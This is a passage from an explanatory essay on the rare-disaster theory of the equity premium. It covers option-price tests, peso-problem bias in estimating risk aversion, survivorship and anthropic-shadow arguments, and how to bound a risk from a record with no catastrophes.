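Speed matters because the standard theory compares the value of a dollar this year with its value next year. If consumption falls by 40 percent in one year and γ = 4, a dollar becomes 7.7 times as valuable. If the same fall takes four years, consumption drops by 12 percent a year, and a dollar becomes 1.67 times as valuable each year. The yearly loss times the extra value of a dollar is 0.12 × 0.67, or 0.08, which adds up to 0.32 over four years, compared with 2.69 for the sudden fall. If disasters begin at a rate of 1.7 percent a year, the slower fall reduces the disaster premium from 4.6 percentage points to about 0.5. A 4.6-point premium would require a new disaster about every seven years, and the economy would spend more than half its time in one.

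Defenders reply that people also care about the future. In the calculation above, the value of a dollar in a given year depends only on that year's consumption. With the preferences that Epstein, Zin and Weil described, bad news about later years can make a dollar more valuable today. When a war breaks out, share prices may fall at once, while consumption has barely dropped. Shareholders then lose money just as their prospects become much worse, so they demand a large premium for holding shares even though consumption doesn't collapse in any single year.

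Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson, Barro and Ursua built a model along these lines, which they published in 2013, and fitted it to consumption data for 24 countries. In their estimates, a typical disaster takes six years to reach its lowest point. Consumption falls by about 30 percent in total, and countries later regain about half of the loss. Barro and Ursua report how much risk aversion the model needs to produce a premium of 5 points, after removing the effect of company debt:

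| Disasters in the model | γ needed |
|---|---|
| Sudden and permanent | 3.0 |
| Gradual and permanent | 4.4 |
| Gradual and partly reversed | 6.4 |

The reply therefore answers most of the objection about speed, since a γ of 4.4 is far below the mid-twenties. Recoveries are a bigger problem for the explanation. Someone with γ = 6.4 would refuse any 50-50 gamble that could permanently reduce their consumption by more than about 12 percent, however large the possible gain. With γ = 3, the limit is about 29 percent. Barro and Ursua themselves consider a γ of 6 implausibly high.

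The reply also assumes that shares and consumption move in a particular way during disasters, which is hard to check. Barro and Ursua found that the two do not fall closely enough together to explain the average return on shares. They could match it only by interpreting the timing "flexibly", and they acknowledge that a convincing account needs a model of when each should fall. Ghosh and Julliard allowed for delay by measuring consumption over the eight years after each return, the length of the longest disaster in the international record. On American data they still estimated γ at 39. Their test allows for consumption that falls late, but not for people who respond to bad news in advance.

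Records of share prices have gaps in the years that matter most to the rare-disaster explanation, and better data may never exist. Returns are missing for France in 1940 and 1941, for Spain from 1936 to 1940 and for several other countries during wars, often because the exchanges closed. Where trading continued, governments sometimes controlled prices.

In an earlier version of their paper, Julliard and Ghosh raise two further objections. One is that Barro assumed consumption falls as much as GDP. The newer consumption data largely remove this objection, because they require about the same γ as the GDP data. The other comes from Laurence Copeland and Yanhui Zhu, who extended Barro's model to two countries. With Barro's own numbers, they found a premium far below the actual one, because people who own shares in both countries lose less when only one collapses. This matters less when disasters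 strike countries together, as they usually do in Barro and Jin's estimates, so owning foreign shares would have helped less in the world wars than in a local crisis.

### What share options imply

Option prices help make up for the shortage of disasters in the data, because people pay for insurance against a crash whether or not one occurs. A put option on a share index pays out if the index falls below a set level, called the strike price. Comparing the prices of puts with different strike prices shows how much investors will pay for protection against falls of different sizes.

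Backus and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2011, using options on the Standard and Poor's 500 index from 1987 to 2003. Option prices alone give risk-neutral probabilities, which are the true probabilities multiplied by the value of a dollar in each state and rescaled to add up to one. To separate the true probabilities from the dollar values, they used estimates of the probabilities based on actual share returns. They then assumed that dividends respond to consumption in a fixed proportion, which let them translate falls in share prices into falls in consumption.

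In the models of Backus and colleagues (2011), consumption grows smoothly apart from ordinary noise and occasional jumps. The next table compares their figures for jumps similar to those in Barro's data with their figures for the jumps that option prices imply. The jumps are measured in logarithms.

| | Macroeconomic data | Option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of jumps per year | 0.01 | 1.39 |
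| Average size of a jump | −30% | −0.6% |
| Yearly chance that consumption falls by more than about 8% | 0.90% | 0.86% |
| Yearly chance that it falls by more than about 14% | 0.79% | 0.02% |
| γ | 5.4 | 10.1 |

In both models, consumption falls by more than 8 percent a little less than once a century, but the models differ widely on much larger falls. A fall of more than 14 percent happens about once in 130 years in one model and once in 5,000 in the other. If the model based on options is right, investors were worried about bad recessions rather than collapses like those in Barro's data.

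Option prices do support part of the disaster explanation. Backus and colleagues found that large downward jumps contribute substantially to the price of risk in both models. Selling crash insurance has been so profitable that the value of a dollar must vary more across states of the economy than the equity premium alone implies. The evidence counts much more strongly against very large disasters than against a general fear of bad outcomes.

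Their comparison assumes that the risk of a disaster never changes. Seo and Wachter (2013), in *Option Prices in a Model with Stochastic Disaster Risk*, show that this assumption causes much of the conflict. They express option prices as implied volatilities. An option's implied volatility is the standard deviation of share returns at which the Black-Scholes formula gives the option's price, so a higher price means a higher implied volatility. With a constant risk of disaster, share prices hardly move in ordinary times, so an option that pays after a small fall is worth little. For strikes at the current level of the index, implied volatility is below 10 percent in such a model but was over 20 percent in the market.

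When the risk of disaster varies over time, share prices are more volatile in ordinary times, so ordinary options are worth much more. In Seo and Wachter's model, the implied volatility is about 21 percent for strikes at the current level of the index, the same as in the data. For strikes 6 percent lower, it is 23 percent, compared with 24 percent in the data. The match is more impressive because they didn't fit the model to option prices. They kept the international disaster sizes and took the other parameters from an earlier model of share prices.

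A model with only one source of variation in the probability of disaster could not explain how option prices vary over time. When the probability rises in that model, options with high and low strikes become more expensive together. But in the market, the gap in implied volatility between options with strikes 15 percent below the index and those at the index ranged from about 6 to 18 points. Seo and Wachter matched these movements by adding a second, slower source of variation. In their extended model, the probability of disaster averages 2 percent a year but has a median of only 0.37 percent, so it is usually small and occasionally very large.

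Seo and Wachter also criticise the consumption jumps that Backus and colleagues inferred. If consumption jumped more than once a year, American consumption should have been fairly volatile after the Second World War. But its standard deviation was below 2 percent for sixty years, and they calculate that the probability of this would be less than one in a million if jumps were that frequent. This is a strong argument against that pattern of jumps, but it does not establish that large disasters are likely, because share prices can also jump for reasons unrelated to consumption.

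Defenders of the rare-disaster explanation cite a study by Tim Bollerslev and Viktor Todorov, which used options that pay only after a large fall in the share market within a short time. Barro and Ursua report that the study's median premium for rare events from 1996 to 2008 was 5.6 percentage points, out of an equity premium of about 7. This is good evidence that investors pay heavily to avoid share market crashes. But the study used only financial prices, so it could not test whether investors also feared a collapse in consumption.

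### The losses that data measure worst

Even if everyone agreed on how often disasters happen, the premium would depend heavily on how bad they are. With a disaster probability of 1.7 percent a year and γ = 4, the premium for sudden and permanent disasters is 1.6 points if consumption falls by 30 percent, 4.6 points if it falls by 40 percent and 12.8 points if it falls by 50 percent. A few wartime records can't narrow down this range very well, so the predicted premium could be too small, about right or far too large.

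Rarer events make this worse. A collapse of 80 percent would be larger than any in Barro and Ursua's data. If it had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, it would add 5 points to the premium by itself, because a dollar would be worth 625 times as much as usual during the collapse. Yet there is a 70 percent chance that 3,500 independent country-years would include no such collapse, and that chance is higher if disasters strike many countries at once.

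Barro and Jin's power law extends the pattern of observed disasters to unseen ones, but that pattern is uncertain. The premium is finite only if risk aversion, γ, is smaller than the power law's α. Barro and Ursua estimate α at 4.2 from consumption data, with a standard error of 0.9. Two standard errors below that estimate, α is 2.4, which would make the premium infinite with Barro and Jin's γ of 3.

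Martin Weitzman showed in 2007 that the premium can be infinite even if consumption growth follows an ordinary bell curve, a result Barro and Ursua mention briefly. Investors who don't know the standard deviation of growth have to estimate it from n past years, and they must allow for the possibility that it is larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible values gives a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve.

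Let x be a fall in the logarithm of consumption. The value of a dollar then grows in proportion to e^(γx). Under a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ, the probability of such a fall shrinks like e^(−x²/2σ²), which is eventually faster than the value of a dollar grows. Under the t distribution, the probability shrinks only at a rate of roughly 1/xⁿ. For large enough x, the value of a dollar grows faster than this probability shrinks, so its average is infinite. More years of data make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of years.

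This does not amount to a forecast of infinite premiums. With fifty years of data and γ = 4, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls only once consumption is down to a few millionths of its normal level, which nobody could survive. A modeller can keep the premium finite by setting a lower limit on consumption or an upper limit on volatility, but the premium then depends on that limit, and past data are of very little help in choosing it. A longer sample would eventually include the missing event in the usual peso problem, but some of the events that matter here are too extreme for any record to include.

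### Dark matter

Chen, Dou and Kogan (2024), in *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models*, offer a way to measure this kind of dependence. They use "dark matter" to mean parameters that are hard to measure directly but strongly affect a model's results, by analogy with the unseen matter that cosmologists infer from its effects. Researchers commonly defend such parameters by arguing that the data do not reject them and that their success in explaining prices is evidence in their favour. This defence is close to circular if a researcher chose the parameters to explain those prices.

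Their measure compares how much a researcher can learn about a model's parameters from economic data such as consumption with how much the researcher can learn by also assuming that the model prices assets correctly. If the second amount is much larger, most of the apparent knowledge about the parameters comes from that assumption.

Consumption data alone give an imprecise estimate of the disaster probability. In a simplified calculation for one country, a century of data with a true probability of 1.7 percent a year would give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The equity premium adds information. If the model is right, γ is 4, and every disaster is a fall of 40 percent, each percentage point of disaster probability adds about 2.7 points to the premium. Mehra and Prescott measured the premium with a standard error of 1.76 points, which implies a standard error of about 0.65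 points for the disaster probability. The two sources together give as precise an estimate as five centuries of consumption data, or 31 centuries if disasters are falls of 50 percent.

Chen and colleagues, who use a rare-disaster model as one of their two main illustrations, treat a high value of the measure as a warning that tests have little power to reject the model and that the model will probably fit new data poorly. A high value does not show that the model is false. If investors do price assets as the model assumes, share prices contain information that would otherwise take centuries to collect. But if the premium has another cause, the estimated risk of disaster will be wrong, and the consumption data are too imprecise to reveal the error.

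Letting the probability vary over time, as Seo and Wachter do, adds more quantities that nobody can observe. Investors may not know the risk either, and Wachter and Zhu (2024), in *Learning with Rare Disasters*, model people who have to infer a hidden, changing probability of disaster. These people can rationally believe the risk is high for years after it has become low. This helps explain why share prices are so volatile, but it also makes the theory compatible with a long mismatch between investors' fears and the disasters that occur.

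One remedy is to measure perceived disaster risk without using asset prices. Naebi (2026) took professional forecasters' probabilities of very low GDP growth and used them as the disaster risk in models by Barro, François Gourio and Gabaix. The test was designed to give an upper bound on what the models could explain, and all three still failed to account for the equity premium.

This is a serious difficulty for the idea that disaster risk alone explains the premium, because the forecasters' answers do not depend on any theory of share prices. The strength of the objection depends on whether those answers match what shareholders fear. Forecasters thinking about the next few quarters may leave out a world war altogether, or round down to zero the 1 or 2 percent chance of disaster that Barro's explanation depends on.

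## Estimating when the disaster is missing by chance or by survival

A disaster can be missing from a record because it happened not to occur, or because it destroyed whatever would have recorded it. A collapse could have happened in the United States since 1945, but by luck none did. Russian share price records stop in 1917 because the revolution closed the stock exchange and made the shares worthless. Both kinds of gap make shares look better than they are. A long enough sample eventually corrects for luck, but not for disasters that remove their victims from the data.

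### Fitting a model to calm years

Economists who estimate risk aversion from share prices usually use the generalized method of moments, which Lars Peter Hansen introduced in 1982. A moment is an average. The theory implies that certain averages are zero, and the researcher looks for the parameter values that bring those averages as close to zero as possible in the sample. Here the theory is that a dollar invested in any asset should return, on average, a dollar's worth of value, once each outcome is weighted by how much people need the money at the time. So for every asset the average of

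β × (consumption growth)^(−γ) × (return) − 1

should be zero. Growth and return are ratios, such as 1.02 for a rise of 2 percent. The discount factor β measures patience and is normally a little below 1, because people prefer to consume sooner. If an average is still not zero after the fitting, the remainder is called the pricing error.

In 2009, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson published estimates of this model from postwar American data on shares and Treasury bills. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM* reports their estimates as γ = 89.8 and β = 1.41, with a pricing error of 2.71 percent a year. Someone with that γ would give up about 0.4 percent of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 1 percent of it. A β of 1.41 means that people value future consumption more than present consumption. The pricing error is also odd, because the model has two parameters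 to fit two averages, yet no values of β and γ removed the error.

Juan Carlos Parra-Alvarez, Olaf Posch and Andreas Schrimpf, who wrote *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM*, trace these results to the missing disasters. The averages should be zero only if they include disaster years, when a dollar is worth several times as much as usual. In a disaster-free sample, they are below zero even at the true values of β and γ. In the simplest version of their model, the average for shares is

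exp[λ(1 − e^((γ−1)d))] − 1,

where λ is the yearly rate of disasters and d is the fall in the logarithm of consumption. With λ = 1.7 percent, d = 0.4 (a fall of about 33 percent) and γ = 4, this is −3.9 percent. For a completely safe asset it is −6.5 percent, because a safe asset keeps its value in the disaster, when money matters most.

The method of moments treats these shortfalls as a sign that β and γ are wrong, and changes them until the averages are as near zero as possible. In calm years, the model's only explanation for the high return on shares is ordinary risk, which contributes γσ², where σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. The estimate of γ therefore has to rise until ordinary risk accounts for everything:

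estimated γ = true γ + (extra return in calm years due to disasters) / σ².

Because σ² is tiny, a small extra return greatly raises the estimate of γ. If disasters add 1.7 percentage points to the return and σ is 2 percent, the estimate is about 42 too high.

### Simulated economies with a known answer

To test this, Parra-Alvarez and colleagues simulated economies in which they had set γ themselves. Each of the 5,000 simulated histories lasted 50 years. People in the model knew that disasters had a 1.7 percent probability each year, but the researchers kept only histories without one. At that rate, about 43 percent of 50-year histories are disaster-free. The researchers then estimated β and γ in the usual way, and did the same for economies with other kinds of risk.

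| Simulated economy | True γ | Average estimate of γ | Pricing error left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters possible, none occurred | 4 | 805 | none |
| Disasters impossible | 4 | 3.7 | none |
| Disasters possible, none occurred, interest rates vary | 4 | 474 | 2.4% a year |
| No disasters, but slow changes in growth and volatility | 10 | 22 | none |

The first two economies differ only in whether disasters can happen, so the fear of disasters causes the whole bias. But the figure of 805 is larger than it would be in a more realistic economy, because simulated consumption had a standard deviation of only 0.5 percent in calm years. The formula gives an estimate of about 46 with Barro's standard deviation of 2 percent, and roughly 90, the value that Lettau and Ludvigson found, with one of about 1.4 percent. A true γ of 4 could therefore produce the actual estimates without extreme assumptions.

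The third economy also reproduces the leftover pricing error. When interest rates are constant, changing β and γ can cancel the shortfalls exactly, so a researcher would fit the data perfectly with absurd parameter values. When interest rates vary, changing the two parameters often can't cancel the shortfalls. The fourth economy represents the main rival theory, in which investors fear long periods of slow growth. It produces a moderate bias and no pricing error. This favours the disaster explanation, although other departures from the standard model might also leave such an error.

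Parra-Alvarez, Posch and Schrimpf (2022) report in *Supplement to "Peso problems in the estimation of the C-CAPM"* that when the researcher keeps every history, including those with disasters, the average estimate of γ is 357 but the median is 5.4. More than half of the histories contain a disaster, and in most of those the estimate is close to the true value. Nearly all of the excess in the average comes from the disaster-free histories. A researcher with only one history gets either a reasonable estimate or one that is wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

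### What the corrections assume

One of the two corrections that Parra-Alvarez and colleagues propose is to replace the target of zero with the average that theory implies for a disaster-free sample. If that average is −3.9 percent for shares, the researcher can look for the β and γ that produce it. For quarterly American data from 1951 to 2016, this lowers the estimate of γ from 61.7 to 4.1 and that of β from 1.09 to 0.985. For annual data from six rich countries from 1951 to 2008, the corrected estimates of γ are between 5.2 and 7.1.

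This method works only if the sample contains no disasters. German data from 1900 to 2008 do contain them, and the corrected model still had a pricing error of about 4 percent a year on those data. The researcher also has to know how likely and how large disasters are, and how much each asset would lose in one. Parra-Alvarez and colleagues took the probability and size from Barro's work. Barro had already shown that such disasters explain much of the equity premium when γ is 4, so an estimate near 4 is unsurprising once their effect has been subtracted. The data contribute very little to this result, since the corrected American estimate of 4.1 has a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 0.1, which implies a standard error of around 40.

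Their other correction, based on an idea of Jonathan Parker and Christian Julliard, gives each asset its own constant. The constant absorbs whatever shortfall the missing disasters cause, so the researcher does not have to specify the disasters. But with two assets, the two constants alone can fit both averages, so the data cannot determine β and γ. Parra-Alvarez and colleagues therefore used eight assets and assumed that three of them had the same constant. They estimated β = 0.99 and γ = 4.6. The constants also implied a disaster probability of 1.5 percent a year and an average fall of about 41 percent, close to Barro's figures.

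That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Those three assets share a constant because their separate constants had come out similar in an earlier step, where γ was fixed at 4. None of the constants is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the implied disaster could have been much larger or smaller. A constant also absorbs any lasting gap between theory and returns, including one due to trading costs or mispricing.

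### Simulating the disasters that did not happen

To add the missing disasters to the data, Joachim Grammig and Jantje Sönksen simulated ten million quarters of a US-like economy for *Consumption-Based Asset Pricing with Rare Disaster Risk* (2015). Each began as a real quarter, drawn at random from the 267 between 1947 and 2013. In a small fraction of the simulated quarters, they added a disaster by cutting both consumption and the return on shares by amounts drawn from a curve fitted to collapses of GDP in 35 countries. They then looked for the γ at which the averages in the real, calm data matched the values implied by the simulated disasters.

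Their estimates of γ ranged from 3.5 to 7.0 over many variants of the method, and nearly all of the estimates of β were slightly below 1. They also used the simulation to find how much real data a conventional estimate would need. In histories of 267 quarters, some of which included disasters, the conventional method gave an average γ of over 100 for the share market as a whole. With 1,000 quarters the average was between 10 and 18. It took 5,000 quarters, or 1,250 years, to get an average near 5 with a standard deviation of less than 2, so waiting for a longer sample is not a practical remedy.

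The simulation also requires share returns during disasters, which are poorly recorded. Grammig and Sönksen tried several assumptions about the correlation between share losses and falls in consumption, from none to almost perfect, and their estimates barely changed. But in most variants they drew share losses from the same distribution as falls in consumption, so these tests don't show what would happen if shares typically lost half or twice as much. Their standard errors also leave out the uncertainty about how likely and how large disasters are.

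The 2015 method also compresses a collapse that took years into a single quarter, a weakness Ghosh and Julliard had criticised in Barro's work. *Empirical Asset Pricing with Multi-Period Disaster Risk* (Sönksen and Grammig, 2020) models disasters that unfold gradually. Its estimates draw on 89 consumption disasters in 35 countries, which lasted 13 quarters on average and reduced consumption by 27 percent. An economy has a 0.56 percent chance of entering a disaster each quarter and, once in one, an 83 percent chance of staying there for another quarter.

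Although slower disasters should make the premium harder to explain, Sönksen and Grammig estimate a γ of only about 1.5. They acknowledge that this low estimate requires Epstein-Zin-Weil preferences. Their measure of bad news about the future probably also lowers the estimate. They use the return on the share market for the return on all wealth, so a fall in share prices raises the value of a dollar in their formula. If γ is 1.5 and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 2, halving share prices makes a dollar four times as valuable, before any change in consumption. This exaggerates the effect for people whose wealth is mostly their future wages.

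### Markets that left no data

All of these methods assume that the surviving record is an accurate history of what happened. Survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the markets, firms or histories that lasted long enough to leave data, is a different problem. Suppose that shares in a market return 5 percent in every year that the market survives, but that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a total loss. The true mean return is

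0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 percent.

Of a hundred such markets, about 37 will still exist after a century, and each will show an average return of exactly 5 percent. Pooling countries helps when a disaster is missing by luck, but it would not help here if only the 37 survivors were pooled. The remedy is to start from a list of the markets that existed at the beginning and count those that disappeared as losses. An investor who put a dollar into each of the hundred would have about 48 times the original sum, an annual return of 3.95 percent, while the survivors' 5 percent would imply 131 times.

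*Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) showed that survival can also distort the relation between risk and return. In a simple example, two markets start at 100, and each year prices are equally likely to rise or fall, by 10 percent in the calm market and 40 percent in the volatile one, so the expected return in both is zero. A market closes for good and drops out of the data if its price falls below 70. The calm market can't fall that far in two years, but the volatile market closes if it falls in the first year, so it survives only if it gained 40 percent. In the second year it goes to 196 or 84, for an average return of zero. The volatile markets in the data have therefore earned an average of 20 percent a year over the two years, while the calm markets have earned an average of zero.

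A researcher would conclude that investors earn a reward for volatility, though none exists. In the example, as Brown and colleagues also found, average returns in surviving markets are higher near the beginning of the record than near the end. This can make returns look predictable from past returns when they are not.

### How much of the American return was survival?

To find out how unusual the United States was, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share price indexes for 39 countries. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the most of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, an investment would grow to about 23 times its original value at the American rate and to less than twice its original value at the median rate. These figures leave out dividends,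 so shareholders everywhere earned more.

The exact gap between American and foreign returns depends on the data. An earlier version, *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (Goetzmann and Jorion 1997), reported returns of about 5 percent for the United States and 1.5 percent elsewhere. According to the NBER's summary of the same title, American share prices were about as volatile as those of other countries, so the higher return was not a reward for greater volatility.

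Luck could account for a lead of this size. If annual changes in share prices have a standard deviation of 20 percent, their 75-year average has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Among 39 independent markets with the same true growth rate, the best would beat the typical one by about 5 points on average, more than the 3.5 points Jorion and Goetzmann found. Real markets move together somewhat, which reduces the expected lead, but not by enough to rule out luck. Much of the research on the equity premium uses data from the country whose market did best.

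*Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Li and Xu, 2002) argues that survival matters little for the premium, because a large bias would require markets to fail far more often than they have. In the example above, the bias roughly equals the hazard rate, the probability of failure per year for a market that has not failed yet. A bias of 3.5 points would therefore require a hazard rate of about 3.5 percent, which would give a market less than a 3 percent chance of lasting a century. Most of the large markets of 1900 are still open. Russia and China are the best-known total losses, and two failures among some two dozen markets over more than a century imply a hazard rate below 0.1 percent.

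This is a good answer to the claim that total losses explain the premium. It is a less convincing answer to the broader worry, because a market can do very badly without disappearing, as Germany's and Japan's did in the 1940s, and researchers can still leave it out because it lacks continuous data.

Survival also affects the equity premium less than it affects the return on shares, because revolutions tend to wipe out bondholders as well as shareholders. A risk that destroys both assets, such as the nuclear war in Barro's example, leaves the difference between their returns almost unchanged.

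Later estimates from broader samples suggest a moderate bias. In *The Worldwide Equity Premium* (2006), Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton studied returns, including dividends, in 17 countries from 1900 to 2005. The premium over Treasury bills was 5.5 percent a year in the United States and 4.7 percent for their world index. This gap is much smaller than the one between the United States and the median country, partly because the index gives most weight to the largest markets, which generally did well. The 17 countries were mostly survivors, but adding Russia would change little. It made up about 6 percent of the world's share market in 1900, and losing 6 percent of a portfolio lowers the return over a century by about 0.06 percentage points a year.

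Limiting survivorship bias changes the estimated risk of a bad outcome more than the estimated average return. Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, used data for 39 developed countries from 1841 to 2019, chosen to limit this bias. They estimated a 12 percent chance that someone who holds a diversified portfolio of domestic shares for 30 years will lose money after inflation.

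### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Historians can find out what happened to a closed stock exchange, but some catastrophes would leave no one to study them. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that this biases estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. People can look back only on a history that allowed them to exist, so they would never find a recent event that wiped out their ancestors, however common such events are. The researchers call this hidden part of the possible past the anthropic shadow.

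Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some period, and Q the probability that intelligent life still arises or survives if one happens. Among the planets that have observers at the end of the period, the proportion with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening (P) and observers have a 20 percent chance of surviving it (Q), 2.2 percent of surviving observers will find it in their past. If they took that frequency for the true risk, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of 4.6. For rare events the factor is close to 1/Q, so the underestimate is small for disasters that most people would survive and extreme for those that almost nobody would. It is also largest for the recent past. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago left time for humans to evolve, but a similar impact ten thousand years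 ago might have left nobody to study it.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this is a bias like survivorship bias in finance. Both sides accept the arithmetic about planets but disagree over whether people should treat their own survival as evidence. If they should, the probability of surviving with a clean record is 1 − P. An indestructible outside observer would use the same probability, so a clean record is ordinary evidence against a high risk and needs no correction.

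Defenders of the shadow say that people should take their existence as given, which makes the probability of a clean record (1 − P) / (1 − P + PQ). If people instead count their survival as evidence, a clean record is 1.8 times as likely under a risk of 10 percent as under a risk of 50 percent. If they take their existence as given, the ratio is less than 1.2 when Q is 20 percent. When Q is zero, the ratio is exactly 1, so a clean record contains no information about the risk.

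A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie supports Thomas's side. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but surviving is still strong evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, humanity's survival can still be evidence that the risk of extinction was low, even though nobody could have observed extinction.

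The case is less clear if the universe contains many inhabited planets. Some observers will then exist whether the risk is high or low, and all of them will find that they survived. Under one proposed rule, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Being on a surviving planet is then weak evidence about the risk, and the shadow remains. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, adds weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. High risks leave fewer survivors, so this lowers their probability by just enough to remove the shadow. But the rule also favours any theory merely for implying a vast population, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

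Christopher King's essay *Anthropically Blind* (2023) objects on practical grounds that people who believed in the shadow would act against their own earlier plans. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world is completely safe or has a 50 percent chance of destruction each year. Its inhabitants can pay for a costly shelter, and at the start they agree on what to do if they are still alive after ten years. Only one in 1,024 of the dangerous worlds lasts that long, so they would plan to stop paying by then unless the shelter were very cheap. If they later ignored their survival as evidence, they would still see a 50 percent chance that their world is dangerous and would go on paying. The objection is strong for anyone who thinks a good rule of inference should lead to the same action before and after the evidence arrives. Supporters of the self-sampling assumption can reply that what to believe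 and what to plan are different questions.

Lunar craters can avoid this dispute in some cases because, as Ćirković and his colleagues point out, they record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived them. If the Earth had far fewer recent large craters than the Moon's record implies, after allowing for erosion, that would be a sign of the shadow. Sara Mazrouei and colleagues (2019) compared the two bodies in *Earth and Moon Impact Flux Increased at the End of the Paleozoic* and found a similar pattern of crater ages over the past 650 million years. However, most of those impacts were much too small to threaten the human species, so the shadow would not have hidden them. There is no comparable independent record for catastrophes that people might cause.

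## How much a record with no catastrophe can show

Suppose a catastrophe would certainly have left a trace, so survivorship is not a problem. The length of a clean record then puts an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is very high when the record is short.

### The rule of three

If an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, researchers reject any value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The values that remain satisfy

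(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, or p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After four years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on its annual probability is 53 percent. An event with an even chance of happening each year would fail to occur in four years about 6 percent of the time, which is too often for the usual 5 percent convention to exclude it.

When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can exclude, with 95 percent confidence, a risk of death above about 1 percent.

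| Quiet years | Exact limit on the yearly risk | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 22 | 13% | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Mexico held the peso fixed for twenty-two years. That record rules out only yearly devaluation risks above about 13 percent, so it is consistent with the 7 percent risk that futures prices implied.

The 95 percent confidence attached to these limits means that if the true risk were above the limit, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. It does not mean that the risk has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit. Suppose nine in ten machines in a warehouse have a 60 percent chance of failing each year, and the rest have a 1 percent chance. A machine picked at random runs for four years without failing, which puts the upper limit on its yearly risk at 53 percent. Only 2.6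 percent of the high-risk machines would last that long, compared with 96 percent of the low-risk ones, but there are nine times as many high-risk machines. The chance that this machine is high-risk, and so above the limit, is still 19 percent.

The limit is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. Decision Science News simulated processes with true defect rates of 0.1 to 0.3 percent and found that when testing stopped halfway to the first defect, almost all of the limits were above the true rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If a century passes without any of ten kinds of accident, the limit for each kind is about 3 percent a year. The ten limits add up to 30 percent, but the limit for an accident of any kind, calculated from the same record, is also about 3 percent.

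### What the prior contributes

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a clean record, one must first judge how plausible different risks were before seeing the record. Bayes's rule then multiplies the odds between two risks by the ratio of the record's probabilities under each. Four quiet years have a 96 percent chance if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and a 66 percent chance if it is 10 percent. The ratio is only about 1.5 to 1, so someone who began with even odds should now put 59 percent on the lower risk. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 1.1, so reaching 20 to 1 takes 32 quiet years in total. Distinguishing a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent equally clearly takes about 330 years.

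In practice the risk could have any value, so the prior, which describes beliefs before the data, has to cover the whole range. Statisticians often use a beta distribution, which works like an imaginary earlier record with a events and b quiet trials. After n real trials without an event, the probability of one in the next trial is

a / (a + b + n).

The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every risk between zero and 100 percent as equally likely. After four quiet years, it gives a probability of 1/6, or about 17 percent, of a catastrophe in the next year.

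| Prior | Before any data | After 4 quiet years | After 50 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 17% | 1.9% | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 50% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Centred on 1%, fairly firm (a = 1, b = 99) | 1% | 0.96% | 0.67% | 0.09% |
| Centred on 1%, loose (a = 0.1, b = 9.9) | 1% | 0.71% | 0.17% | 0.01% |

After four years without a catastrophe, the estimates range from 0.7 to 17 percent, and nearly all of the difference comes from the priors. The highest estimate is still ten times the lowest after a thousand years, because for large n the estimate is close to a/n, and more years without a catastrophe don't change a. If the record contained fifty catastrophes, the numerator would be a + 50 and the choice of a would hardly matter.

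The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both common choices for people who claim no prior knowledge, but the uniform prior gives a probability almost twice as high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to use the knowledge one does have. It also warns that deliberately cautious choices can do harm. Suppose a hospital has an old procedure with 20 deaths in 1,000 operations and a new one with no deaths in 50. Someone who treats the new procedure's upper limit of about 6 percent as its risk will keep the old one. If similar new procedures usually have a risk of 1 percent, that decision will lead to more deaths.

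Evidence for a prior has to come from outside the clean record, for example from similar cases elsewhere. Barro's international list of disasters suggests a 1.7 percent chance of disaster a year for a country about which we know nothing else. How much the country's own quiet years should lower that estimate depends on how much risk varies between countries. If they all face the same risk, one country's record adds very little, but if some are much safer than others, a quiet century suggests that the country is one of the safe ones.

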